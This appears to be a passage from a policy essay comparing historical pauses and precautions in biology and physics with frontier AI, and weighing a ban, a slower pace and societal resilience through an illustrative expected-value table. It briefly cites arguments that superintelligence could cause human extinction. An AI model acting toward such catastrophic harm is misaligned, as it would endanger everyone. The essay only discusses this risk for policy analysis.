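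Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case for people who want a pause. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with physical and biological containment matched to the estimated danger. Governments relaxed many of the rules as experience accumulated.

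The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA experiments was efficient because it was brief, sacrificed little and responded to evidence. A rule that required near-certainty of safety might have held up the experiments for much longer and delayed products such as human insulin made by bacteria. But a voluntary pause is harder to arrange in AI, because the companies have investors, competitors and hundreds of billions of dollars in equipment, while the biologists at Asilomar mostly worked in universities and had small laboratories.

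Taleb and colleagues' most disputed conclusion is that they oppose genetically modified crops. They argue that the plants can crossbreed with wild ones, that nobody can then separate them, and that farmers plant single varieties over huge areas. They dismiss the claim that such crops would prevent hunger, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. But they accept small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do local damage that researchers understand fairly well.

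The Parrott Lab, a plant science group, objects that the argument requires modified genes to spread into other crops, the resulting plant to take over the world's food supply, and a disease then to destroy it, and that it ignores the biological obstacles. In their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues say that they had not done a statistical analysis based on biological experiments. They also say that nobody expects an expert on roulette to be a carpenter. That is true, but whether modified crops could ruin everyone is mainly a biological question. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier for human health than conventional ones, although this doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

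The fear of igniting the atmosphere shows why a low probability isn't enough to dismiss a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and the first test took place in July 1945. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the risk had been above about three in a million. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A rule that ignored probabilities below 0.1% would have allowed a risk more than 300 times as large as Compton's limit.

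Bethe's calculations may have given the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues ask for. However, in 1954 American weapons designers failed to foresee how one form of lithium would behave, and the Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Bethe's calculations were different and had a large margin of safety, but people who are confident about physics can miss something important.

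The Large Hadron Collider had better evidence of safety. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had produced collisions of at least the same energy throughout the Earth's history. This resembles the long natural record that Taleb and colleagues rely on, and it is one reason an investigation could end with permission to proceed.

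Frontier AI has no comparable natural record, and nobody has an equivalent of Bethe's calculation for it. Unlike with printing, many specialists can describe how AI might cause extinction, and they put the probability well above 0.1%. A person can therefore treat AI differently from the other six cases without special pleading. But the ruin rule would require near-certainty of safety before each potentially dangerous release, and no realistic number of tests could provide that. Applied strictly, the rule would amount to a permanent ban on such systems, which many people who worry about AI would reject.

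Past false alarms don't settle the matter either. In an exchange with readers about failed predictions, Scott Alexander gave the example of a dictator in his nineties. If people keep predicting his death and he keeps surviving, they shouldn't conclude that he is immortal. One reader gave a case where failed predictions do count. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After one quiet day she should hardly change her mind, but after 990 she should put the chance that it will still happen at about 50%. Critics of AI warnings are therefore right that failed predictions should count for something, but how much depends on whether the people who gave the warnings said the danger would have appeared by now.

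### A ban, a slower pace or better defences

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on developing it, under which governments would monitor advanced computer chips, even in fairly small numbers, and be ready to destroy an illegal data centre if nothing else worked.

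Others want to slow down instead. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slower pace in July 2026, and Amodei addressed the same subject in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

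In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because depending on those few would make society more fragile.

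The proposals correspond roughly to kinds of precaution that Turner and Hartzell distinguish. A ban is abstinence, and a slower pace is mainly prevention, which makes the harm less likely. Resilience includes mitigation, which makes the harm smaller, and repair afterwards. The choice between them depends heavily on how likely and how bad the harm is.

Suppose that resilience removes a tenth of the risk of extinction and does not reduce the value of success overall, because it also prevents ordinary accidents. A slower pace removes half of the risk and reduces the value of success to 0.97. A ban removes nine tenths of the risk and reduces the value to 0.9, but it adds a 2% risk of extinction from a war over enforcement. The table gives the expected value of each policy under these invented numbers.

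| Risk without any policy | Resilience | Slower pace | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.881 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.922 | 0.873 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.728 | 0.837 |

Resilience is the best policy up to a risk of about 7%, a slower pace is best between about 7% and 22%, and a ban is best above that. A proportionate response should depend on the size of the risk in this way, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares can call for extreme measures on AI without wanting to ban other technologies. Someone who thinks the risk is about 1% can reject their ban without ignoring the danger.

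The table also shows that applying a rule consistently can mislead. A rule against anything with at least a 1% risk of extinction rules out the ban because of the war it might cause, even when the ban would save far more lives than it endangers. But if the risk of war were 10% instead of 2%, the ban would be the best policy only when the risk from AI was above about 40%. Supporters of a ban therefore need to estimate the danger of enforcing it as carefully as the danger of AI.

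Slowing AI development is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. Outside evaluators could help by finding faults earlier, but coordination between companies may fail if one thinks it can gain by cheating, or if a government encourages it to keep going.

Resilience is the easiest policy to support and works well against fraud, cyberattacks and faulty medical advice. It includes measures that Taleb and colleagues favour for any connected system, such as barriers that stop a failure from spreading. Taleb and colleagues are much more suspicious of adding a new intervention to fix an old danger, and would probably distrust a plan to defend against dangerous AI by deploying more AI. But the usefulness of resilience depends partly on Narayanan and Kapoor being right about the pace of change. Backup systems and trained staff help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but no such measures would help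 humanity recover from extinction.
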